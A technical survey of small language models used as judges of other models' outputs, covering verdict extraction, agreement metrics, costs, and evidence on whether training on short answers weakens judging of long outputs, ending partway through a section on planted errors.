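# Small language models as judges of other models' outputs: training on short answers and the reliability of automated evaluation

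## How one language model judges another's output, and how the judge is checked

Language models now write far more text than people have time to grade, so researchers and companies often use another language model to grade it, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The *judge* scores, compares or marks an output, and the *generator* is the model that wrote it. Judges rank models on leaderboards, mark benchmark answers, and supply the feedback signal when developers train new models. These jobs can take tens of thousands of verdicts, so the judge is often a *small model* to save money. A small model here has up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and runs on a single graphics card.

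### One judgement, from prompt to verdict

The judge's input, called the prompt, contains the original question, the generator's output and an instruction about the kind of verdict wanted. It may also contain a *rubric* (a written list of criteria to apply) or a *reference answer* (an answer known to be correct or written by an expert). The judge then writes a response, and a short program searches it for the verdict.

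Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran this procedure with 16 small judges in *SLMJURY*, mostly on questions with a definite right answer. Suppose the question asks for the total price of some books, the reference answer is 280 dollars, and the generator's working ends in 295. The shorter of their two prompts gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the working, and tells it to compare only the final answers and reply with one word, Correct or Incorrect. The judge may write at most 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The longer prompt asks for an explanation followed by a verdict in a box, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

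Models do not always keep to the format, so the program that extracts the verdict tries six patterns in order. It looks for a boxed verdict, then one in bold, then a label such as "verdict:", then a reply that opens with one of the two verdict words, then a concluding sentence of a standard form. If none of these match, it takes whichever of the two words comes last in the text. This last rule can misread a reply, since a closing remark like "this is not correct" could be extracted as Correct. A reply that matches no pattern is recorded as undefined and counted as an error by the judge. The best of the 16 judges gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time.

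Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested Vicuna-13B, an early chat model with 13 billion parameters, as a judge. The program that read its verdicts failed to parse 22.5% to 78.8% of them, depending on the prompt. Often the model had named the better answer in a clear English sentence, but not in a format the program recognised.

Open-ended questions have no single right answer to compare against, so the prompt has to describe quality in words. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is told to write a short explanation, then give a letter for the winner or for a tie. It is also told not to favour an answer for its position or length, but their tests showed that these warnings do not remove either bias. Other designs vary how much the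 judge writes before choosing. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one judge that names its preferred response without explanation and another that writes its own answer to the question before analysing both candidates.

### Scoring one output, comparing two, ranking several

In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one output on its own or marks it correct or incorrect. In *pairwise* judging, it compares two outputs for the same question and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie. In *listwise* judging, it considers several outputs at once and either ranks them all or only picks the best, as in the four-candidate test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

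The choice between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring depends on what the verdict is for. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is the main way to collect preferences for training, while a teacher grading one student's proof against a rubric needs an absolute score with partial credit. Pairwise judging also becomes expensive quickly, since six models give 15 pairs per question and twenty give 190, whereas the number of pointwise scores grows only in proportion to the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge changes.

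Researchers can turn scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring output as the preferred one, which lets them compare protocols on one scale. When two scores are equal, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning* gives the judge half credit, while Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, give credit only if the human label was also a tie. If the humans always preferred one side, a judge that gave every output a 7 would get 50% under the first rule and zero under the second.

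### Judges that write and judges that only score

Everything so far describes a *generative judge*, which writes its verdict as text. The main alternative is a *classifier reward model* (also known as a scalar reward model), which has a numerical output layer in place of the part that predicts words. It reads a question and a response and returns a single number. As *JudgeBench* describes, it compares two responses by scoring each independently and choosing the one with the higher score. *RightDiff* (2026) makes the same distinction, and describes generative models as writing a judgement before choosing a preferred response.

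The name "reward model" comes from training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a model to follow users' requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. The reward model is commonly trained to predict preferences from the difference between two responses' scores. If responses A and B get scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, and training changes the reward model until the responses people preferred tend to score higher.

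A classifier reward model always produces a readable verdict, and because it scores each response alone, the order of presentation cannot affect the score. But it gives no reasons, and a user cannot easily change what the score measures by putting a new rubric in the prompt. A generative judge accepts new instructions and can explain its verdicts, but it uses more tokens and can fail in more ways.

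The boundary is somewhat blurred. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. The terms also overlap. *RewardBench* (2024) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for the general technique and reserves "generative reward modeling" for cases where the written judgements are used to train another model.

### What instruction tuning does

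A generative judge has to follow its grading prompt, but after its first training stage a language model continues text instead of following instructions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B at this stage is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then runs on through governors, gambling law and calendar facts, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had instruction tuning and the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

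*Instruction tuning* is training on examples of requests and good answers. Each example has an instruction $I$ and a completion $C$ made of tokens $C_1, \dots, C_n$, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets out, and training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(C_t \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}).$$

Training makes the model more likely to write each token of the good answer, given the request. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the loss covers only the answer's tokens, not the request's, so the example answers directly teach the model what to write. This matters for a judge because the long text it has to grade is part of the request, while the answer it must write may be a single word.

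The example answers were mostly short, but the outputs that judges now grade can run to thousands of tokens of reasoning. This difference is the *training mismatch*. Whether it makes judging worse is an empirical question. If it does, the problem is presumably in how the judge reads long outputs, since it has practised writing short verdicts.

### The 2023 result

The case for trusting model judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first-turn answers, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. Zheng and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question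 to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time.

These figures leave out ties. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and any change in its verdict counted as a tie. With ties included, agreement on MT-Bench drops to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, compared with 33% for random verdicts. The 85% figure is based on 859 of the 1,343 votes, slightly under two thirds.

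GPT-4's apparent advantage over the human raters also comes partly from how agreement is calculated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. A fairer ceiling is the 90% rate at which a single rater agreed with the majority. GPT-4's agreement with humans also depended on difficulty, rising from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, and the six models compared included LLaMA-13B, which had not been tuned for conversation. The "over 80%" agreement is a real result, but it would have been different with another mix of easy and hard comparisons.

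This result is also about short texts. Chen and colleagues found that the MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens, with a median of 142, while the reports, surveys and analyses in their own test set average over 9,000.

In a deliberately hard test that swapped the order of two very similar answers, the untuned Vicuna-13B kept its verdict in at most 16.2% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues then trained Vicuna on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to choose one of three fixed outputs (A, B or tie) instead of writing free text. This eliminated unreadable verdicts and raised consistency to 65%. Agreement with human votes, excluding ties, reached 85.5%, close to GPT-4's 87%. These 2023 results suggest that training can turn a small model from a very poor judge into a respectable one, at least on short chat replies.

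### Why people want small judges

Human grading is the expensive option. Zheng and colleagues paid raters 20 dollars for 20 questions. Chen and colleagues spent about 2,260 dollars on expert annotation of 640 long documents, or roughly 3.50 dollars each. A model judge costs much less, and Laddha and colleagues write its bill as

$$\text{cost} = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B),$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $B_{\text{in}}$ the tokens the judge reads per item, $B$ the tokens it writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the prices of reading and writing one token. A small model lowers both prices. A one-word verdict lowers $B$.

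Laddha and colleagues use this formula to calculate that a 10-token verdict is nearly 800 times cheaper than an 8,192-token one. Their figure assumes that reading costs almost nothing, which is doubtful even for short answers and false for long ones. If a written token costs four times as much as a read one, and the longer verdict uses its full allowance, the short verdict is about 60 times cheaper with a 500-token prompt. With a 10,000-token prompt it is only about four times cheaper, because the judge has to read the whole output however short its verdict is. For long outputs, the size of the judge therefore affects the cost more than the length of its verdict does.

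Besides saving money, a small judge can run on an organisation's own machines, so confidential text stays within the organisation. A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a company may change its commercial judge without notice, making scores from different months hard to compare. Local judges can also answer faster. The hardware they need is modest by the field's standards. Laddha and colleagues ran models of up to 4 billion parameters on one older 32-gigabyte graphics card and models of 7 to 14 billion on two. A single newer card with more memory can hold the largest of these models.

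### Checking the judge

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more, usually from human raters. For mathematics, a program can produce the labels by comparing final answers. Sometimes a much larger model provides them, in which case the resulting figure measures agreement with that model and doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It is simple but easily inflated. If people consider 80% of outputs good, a judge that calls every output good regardless of its content agrees with them 80% of the time.

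*Kappa* (in full, Cohen's kappa) corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Take 100 outputs. Humans call 80 of them good, the judge calls 90 good, and the two agree on 82. Those totals fix the rest:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
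| Humans: good | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Humans: bad | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, the judge and the humans would both say good in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both say bad in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so chance agreement is 74%. Observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the judge achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is low because the judge rejected only 6 of the 20 outputs that humans rejected, as the table shows.

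Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Kappas can also differ widely when raw agreement is similar. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found 76% raw agreement between two OpenAI models, with a kappa of 0.51. Laddha and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rate MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 5. It agreed with two much larger models 70% of the time on whether a conversation deserved at least a 4, but its kappa was almost exactly zero.

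*Rank correlation* is better suited to scores than to yes-or-no verdicts. It measures how closely the judge's ordering of outputs matches the humans'. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The most common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. If the two orderings of five outputs differ only by a swap of two neighbours, it is 0.9. For the Qwen2.5-7B ratings it was 0.22, so the scores carried a little information about order even though the pass mark at 4 carried none.

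Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge that gives every output exactly two points more than the humans do has a perfect rank correlation but would be useless for deciding which outputs pass a threshold. *Signed bias* measures this difference in level. It is the judge's average score minus the human average or, for yes-or-no verdicts, the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate. In the table above it is +10 points, because the judge made 14 errors in the generous direction and only 4 in the harsh one. Laddha and colleagues report a smaller bias in the same direction. When their three best judges made errors, 60 to 65% of those errors were wrong answers marked as correct. For a judge that errs on about one item in ten, that adds two or three points to the apparent pass rate.

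Pairwise judging needs one more measure because the order in which the outputs appear can change the verdict, an effect called *position bias*. *Consistent accuracy* counts a pair as right only if the judge picks the correct output in both orders. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 pairs out of 100, right in only one order on 30, and wrong in both on 10. Its average accuracy over the two orders is 75%, and its consistent accuracy is 60%. A judge that always chooses the first output has an average accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero. Papers do not all report accuracy the same way. Chen and colleagues average the two orders, while *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning* reports accuracy for a single random order.

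Studies define *flip rate* differently. In *Reliability without Validity*, the position flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the outputs swap places. Yagubyan instead asks the same question 50 times, with the outputs in random order, and measures the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. The two rates are not comparable because Yagubyan's combines the effect of order with the randomness of text generation.

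The open question is when a small judge, trained mostly on short answers, grades long and reasoning-heavy outputs well enough to replace a stronger model or human raters. Determining whether the short training answers cause its errors on those outputs requires a separate test.

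## What small judges are trained on, and whether short training answers weaken them

A small judge can do badly on long outputs for reasons unrelated to the length of the answers it was trained on. A long output has more steps, any of which can be wrong. It often answers a harder question, and it may come from a stronger generator, whose mistakes can be harder to spot. Accuracy would probably fall on longer outputs even if the judge had been trained on long answers, so comparing its accuracy on short and long outputs isn't enough to show that short training answers weaken it.

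### The hypothesis, stated precisely

Suppose researchers train two copies of the same judge, identical except that $J_{\text{short}}$ learns from short texts and $J_{\text{long}}$ from long ones. Write $\text{Acc}_{\text{long}}(J)$ for a judge's accuracy on long outputs and $\text{Acc}_{\text{short}}(J)$ for its accuracy on short ones. The training-mismatch hypothesis predicts

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{long}}(J_{\text{long}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{long}}(J_{\text{short}}) \;>\; \text{Acc}_{\text{short}}(J_{\text{long}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{short}}(J_{\text{short}}).$$

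The left side is how much long training improves a judge's grading of long outputs. The right side accounts for other advantages of long training texts, which contain more tokens and may come from better models, so they could improve a judge on everything. If $J_{\text{long}}$ is six points better on both long and short outputs, it had better training data. If it is six points better on long outputs but only one point better on short ones, the mismatch accounts for about five points.

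The relevant training texts depend on whether the judge was fine-tuned for judging. An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained to judge, so the relevant texts are the example answers from its instruction tuning. A fine-tuned judge has also been trained on outputs to grade and verdicts on them. Short texts could weaken a judge in two ways.

One way short training answers could weaken a judge is by leaving it unprepared to read long outputs. A judge trained on examples of a few paragraphs may, for instance, have to assess 6,000 tokens of algebra. Off-the-shelf models, however, may already read long documents well enough, because their first training stage used web pages and other text of many lengths.

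Short training answers may also weaken a judge by shortening what it writes. Instruction tuning teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write, because the marker that ends an answer is one of the tokens the model learns to predict. A model whose example answers all ended after a few sentences may finish its verdict before it has checked the steps. Some indirect support comes from Huang, He and colleagues (2026), who note in *Long-form RewardBench* that earlier efforts to make models write at length typically fine-tuned them on synthetic long examples. That approach makes sense only if output length depends to some degree on the length of the examples.

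Limiting each judge to a one-word output separates the routes. The judge then can't write out checks of the steps, however it was trained, so any remaining difference between $J_{\text{short}}$ and $J_{\text{long}}$ probably comes from reading. The same applies to a classifier reward model, which writes nothing.

Few researchers have explicitly stated the hypothesis that training on short answers weakens small judges. Huang and colleagues come closest when they ask whether a judge of long responses needs long responses in its training data. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept overlong wrong answers as correct, and so mislead a model trained with their verdicts as rewards. However, it attributes this risk to the judge's ability, not to short training answers, and does not measure it.

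### How long the texts are

It is plausible that small judges learn from short texts, but most published text lengths are for test data rather than training data. Laddha and colleagues compare 16 off-the-shelf judges but don't report how long the answers were in any model's instruction-tuning data. That idea also fits some current small models poorly. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the 16, was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and always does so.

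For the tests, Chen and colleagues counted the tokens in the candidate outputs of seven widely used benchmarks for judges:

| Benchmark | What the judge has to do | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Follow preferences that change with context | 94 | 89 |
| LLMBar | Spot answers that fail to follow the instruction | 106 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | Compare answers using a rubric and a reference | 177 | 168 |
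| MT-Bench | Agree with people about chat replies | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | Prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | The same, in a later version | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | Identify the objectively correct answer | 446 | 387 |

These means are all under 450 tokens. The shortest task in Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, which asks whether a long piece of model reasoning reaches the right answer, averages 3,053 tokens. A judge could fail on nearly everything over 2,000 tokens and still do well on all seven tests in the table. If a mismatch exists, the usual way of choosing a judge would not reveal it.

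### A long context window is not long training

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Small models now often have windows of 32,000 tokens or more. A large window lets a judge receive a long text but doesn't ensure that it can evaluate that text well.

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the judge gets a question, a supporting document of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more candidate answers, and must choose the best answer given the document. Two of the judges they studied, Selene-Mini and Skywork-Critic, use versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts long inputs, but Tang and colleagues point out that neither judge had been trained on them.

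A judge's context window can also be extended without retraining. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, another small judge, accepts 32,000 tokens, and a method called YaRN raises this to 128,000 by rescaling how the model represents word positions. With YaRN, the judge improved somewhat on long documents but became significantly worse on RewardBench, whose texts are short.

A judge can also lose accuracy on inputs far shorter than the maximum it accepts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with fast "System-1" decision models on the benchmark from Tang and colleagues. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, accepts 65,536 tokens. It chose correctly 78% of the time with 4,000 tokens of context, but its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000, an eighth of its limit. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout. Stronger decision models lost less accuracy than Kev-4B, so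 the judge's ability matters too, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of ability from that of training length.

Tang and colleagues then trained several small models on a mixture of short and long examples, up to 128,000 tokens each. The models first learned to imitate good judgements, then to prefer judgements whose explanation matched the verdict. The table gives accuracy on long-context pairs, averaged over documents from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and on RewardBench.

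| Model | Long context, before | Long context, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 62.1% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Selene-Mini (8B) | 56.5% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern of large gains on long inputs and little or no gain on short ones. However, much of the gain for the two off-the-shelf models may come from learning to give a readable verdict. Both models started below 50%, the score expected from random choice, and Tang and colleagues attribute such scores to badly formatted responses. Selene-Mini, which had already been trained as a judge, gained only 7.4 points.

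The experiment also lacked a control group of models that received the same amount of training on short examples only, which it needed to show that length mattered. The new training also introduced a criterion that earlier judges had largely neglected, whether an answer is faithful to the supplied document. The documents were long, but the answers being judged could be short, and checking a short answer against a long source is a different task from following a long argument.

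In the same data, training on short material seems to have helped two judges with long inputs, contrary to a simple version of the hypothesis. Selene-Mini and Skywork-Critic learned to judge without long examples, yet they scored 56.5% and 55.3% on long-context pairs, about ten points above the off-the-shelf Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training may have helped by teaching them the format, though training on long material may still work better.

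### Whether judges need more room to write

Laddha and colleagues provide most of the evidence on whether short verdicts leave judges too little room for checking. They ran 13 of their judges with both a 10-token and an 8,192-token limit. If lack of room is a problem, the judges should do better with the longer limit.

The longer limit helped 8 of the 13 judges on questions of general reasoning. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B went from 71% to 95%. On mathematics, however, 8 of the 13 did better with the 10-token verdict. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gained 9 points from the longer limit, while Phi-4 lost 2 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.

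The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks, because the judge had the correct answer and, under the short prompt, only had to compare final answers, not check steps. The outputs were also at most 1,024 tokens long. The writing route should matter most when there is no reference answer and the working is long, a condition Laddha and colleagues leave for future work. Their comparison also changes the instruction and the limit together.

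Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning give a slightly better view of the effect of training, because they share a base model and differ mainly in the later training that makes the second one reason at length. On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4's. But Phi-4 agreed slightly better with human ratings of summaries (0.52 against 0.48), and with its 10-token verdict it was also slightly more accurate on questions with a definite answer. So training on long reasoning helped with one kind of judging and made little difference to the others. The MT-Bench comparison is also small, and it measures agreement with other models' scores, not people's.

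Making judges write more doesn't seem to help by itself. *JudgeLRM* (2025), which trains judges to reason, added a bonus for reasoning chains longer than 120 tokens, and results got about 3% worse. If training on short answers does weaken verdicts by changing how judges write, the harm is presumably in what they check, and a judge can write a longer explanation without changing what it checks.

### The direct test of training length

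Huang and colleagues ran the only experiment here that varies the length of the responses a judge trains on. They had a model write instructions to fit existing texts (instruction back-translation), then collected responses from various models and labelled which were better, which gave 30,000 preference pairs. They split the pairs by length into four groups, fine-tuned separate judges on each group, and tested all of them on Long-form RewardBench, whose responses average about 3,000 tokens.

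Half of the judges were classifiers and half were generative. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed between groups trained on different lengths of text, while the generative judges tended to be more accurate when they had trained on longer text. Generative judges built on Qwen were also much more accurate than those built on Llama. Huang and colleagues show the results in a chart, but their text gives neither the accuracies nor the lengths that separate the groups, so the size of the effect of length is hard to state.

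The result for generative judges matches the hypothesis's prediction for long outputs. But all the judges were evaluated on the same long-form test, so the result doesn't show whether those trained on longer text would also have been better on short outputs. They might have been, because longer pairs contain more tokens to learn from and may come from different kinds of question or from stronger generators.

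Training length seems to affect judges through their writing more than their reading, because classifiers and generative judges both read the responses but only generative judges write. If unfamiliar length made reading harder, the classifiers would probably suffer too. However, the generative judges also had a harder reading task, so their sensitivity to training length could still come from reading. A classifier scores each response separately, while for most of the test a generative judge must pick the best of four responses in one prompt, so it may have to read 12,000 tokens where the classifier reads 3,000 at a time. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues inserted errors into responses and found a similar contrast between GPT-4o and one classifier as responses grew longer.

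Unreadable verdicts could also be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues tried three existing fine-tuned judges on the same best-of-four task, and 8% of replies were invalid for Selene-Mini, 23% for the 32-billion-parameter RISE, and 69% for Skywork-Critic. They concluded that most such judges had overfitted to choosing between two responses. If judges trained on short text are more likely to break the required format when the prompt is long, their accuracy will fall even when their judgement is sound. This is still a failure for the user, but it is much easier to fix than poor judgement, for example by restricting the judge to a fixed set of outputs.

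#### Who labelled the test

A more basic objection from Chen and colleagues is that most of the labels in Long-form RewardBench are the verdicts of other language models. For four of its five subsets, which hold 1,126 items, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each question and scored the responses against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response was better than each of three rejected ones. Only the labels in the fifth subset, which has 458 mathematical reasoning items, come from checking the answers.

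The training-length experiment is partly circular because the training and test labels came from the same pipeline. A judge can do well on the test by learning which qualities GPT-4o and Gemini rate highly. A judge trained on long pairs has seen which qualities they rate highly in long responses, so it would have an advantage on a test based on those ratings, whether or not people agree with them.

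In the four subsets that models labelled, chosen responses are on average 33% to 55% longer than rejected ones, compared with only 5% in the mathematics subset. This gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. Huang and colleagues fairly reply that longer responses to such questions often contain more useful information, but a judge that learned only to prefer the longer response would probably still score above chance on those four subsets. The mathematics subset largely avoids this problem, so a training-length effect there would be much more convincing than one on the whole benchmark.

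### When the generators change

A larger study looks at another kind of mismatch with a better design. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ask what happens when a judge trained on the outputs of today's models has to grade those of tomorrow's. They describe the input of a pairwise judge as a draw from

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R},$$

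where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions and $\mathcal{R}$ the distribution of responses, which appears twice because the judge compares two. Training and test inputs can then differ in the questions, in the responses, or in both. The advantage of writing it this way is that an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed.

The study varied the responses by sorting generators into weak and strong groups, based on how often a single attempt solved a problem from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics questions. The weak generators succeeded 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%, with none in between. Each pair shown to the judge contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same generator, so the judge could not pick the correct one by recognising a model's style. The weak and strong sets used the same questions.

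They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, using three recipes for each. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates explanations by GPT-4o that led to the right verdict. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make those explanations more likely than ones that led to the wrong verdict. The third recipe combines the two. All nine judges trained on responses from weak generators did worse on responses from strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points of consistent accuracy. Retraining on strong responses raised accuracy on them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In the table of scores, the 7.6-point gain is for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, although the paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B.

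Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges do not generalise well to stronger generators. Their full table of scores supports a more qualified reading, because the same models also do worse on strong responses before any judge training. The figures below are consistent accuracies on new questions, averaged here over the three recipes.

| Judge | Untrained: weak | Untrained: strong | Trained on weak: weak | Trained on weak: strong | Trained on strong: weak | Trained on strong: strong |
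|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.9% |

Averaged over the three models, the untrained judges drop 3.5 points between weak and strong responses, and the judges trained on weak responses drop 3.6. Training on weak responses improved accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds. So the drop by itself is no evidence of a training mismatch, and seems to reflect the fact that strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect. (The comparison isn't perfect. A judge that guesses at random in each order would get 25%, and Llama-3.1-8B starts so close to this that it has little room to fall.)

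The evidence for a mismatch comes from retraining. Judges trained on strong responses are on average 4.1 points better on strong responses than judges trained on weak ones, and 1.1 points worse on weak responses. With generator strength in place of length, the left side of the inequality is therefore 4.1 and the right side is −1.1, a difference of about five points. The difference is positive for all nine combinations of model and recipe. With roughly 2,500 pairs per test set, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is around 1.4 points, so some of the smaller individual results could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, although the nine judges share most of their test items.

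The effect was smaller outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, judges trained on answers from weak generators scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower on answers from strong ones. Retraining raised scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute than retraining from scratch, giving a judge already trained on weak responses one more round of DPO on strong ones. They write that this leaves little to gain from retraining, but their scores are less encouraging. On strong responses, the extra round gained 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, nothing for Ministral-8B and 0.7 points for Mistral-24B, while retraining from scratch gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points.

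Unfamiliar questions lowered accuracy at least as much as unfamiliar generators did. Singh and colleagues compared questions that had appeared in training with questions that had not, using new responses to both. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by about five points on average and by ten in the worst case. This could confound any study of length, because long outputs usually answer different questions from short ones.

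The study therefore shows that a mismatch between training and test responses can lower a fine-tuned judge's score by several points. It doesn't show that their lengths have to match. Singh and colleagues report no response lengths, and while their strong generators may well have written longer solutions, they may also have used different methods, made subtler errors or laid out their work differently.

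### An experiment for off-the-shelf judges

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on preference data, as did Singh and colleagues. But most people who want a cheap judge download an instruction-tuned model and prompt it, so the relevant training texts are the ordinary answers in that model's instruction tuning. Neither study varied those answers. Comparing existing models would not show whether short training answers weaken a judge, because models that differ in answer length nearly always differ in many other ways. Among the 16 judges Laddha and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B scores 96% on mathematics and 59% on general reasoning with its 10-token verdict, and they suspect that its instruction tuning contained a lot of mathematics. A subject-matter effect that large would hide any plausible effect of length.

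A proper test would start from one base model with no instruction tuning. The experimenters would write one set of requests and two sets of answers, one brief and one showing the full working, with the same conclusions and the same share of errors in both. They would tune one copy of the model on each set. Because the long answers contain more tokens, a third copy should train on additional short examples until its token total matches that of the long-answer copy. No copy would be trained to judge.

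All the copies would then grade the same outputs. To separate length from difficulty, each problem should have a short solution and a long one, either both correct or both containing the same mistake, and a program should check the final answers. One generator should produce all the solutions. The judges should not see a reference answer, because if they did, they could ignore the working.

Each copy should give its verdicts twice, once in a single word and once with several thousand tokens available. If the copy tuned on long answers has an advantage specific to long solutions even when limited to one word, the reading route contributes to it. If the advantage appears only when the judge can write, the writing route is the better explanation. Unreadable replies should be counted separately, because a formatting problem could be mistaken for either effect. It would also help to add a classifier's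 numerical output layer to each copy, train it on the same preference data, and check whether the difference remains when the judge writes nothing.

The experiment would need a fairly large number of solutions because the hypothesis concerns a difference between two differences. With 2,500 solutions in each of the four groups, the standard error would be about two points, or somewhat less because the copies grade the same solutions. That would probably be enough to detect a five-point effect, like the one for generator strength. Detecting a two-point effect with the same confidence would take about six times as many solutions.

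## How judging changes as the output gets longer

Any judge has more to check in a long output, regardless of its training data. One wrong sign can invalidate a 3,000-token algebraic derivation, and the judge has to find it among otherwise correct lines. Page nine of a report may contradict page two, and a judge that checks each page separately will miss the contradiction. An essay can cover its subject thoroughly but barely address the question, so the judge has to weigh coverage against relevance.

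Longer outputs also give a judge more chances to reject correct work. Suppose a judge checks a solution step by step and wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps. If its mistakes are independent, it passes a correct four-step solution 92% of the time, but a correct 16-step solution only 72% of the time. Real judges' mistakes are probably not independent, so the drop may be smaller, but an error rate that hardly matters on short answers can still cause many wrong rejections on long ones.

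### One false sentence in a long response

Huang and colleagues tested how well judges find a local error by planting errors in responses. They took 100 instructions from Long-form RewardBench, leaving out the mathematical ones because an inserted error would disrupt the argument. Gemini 2.5 answered each instruction at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two copies of each response, inserting a false or harmful statement into one and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. The judge had to prefer the copy without the false or harmful statement.

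This produced 7,200 pairs. Each pair probably contains a single error, because 100 instructions with one possible position per 1,000 tokens give 3,600 pairs for each of the two kinds of error. The paper's figure of one insertion per 1,000 tokens could also mean that the longest responses contained eight errors each.

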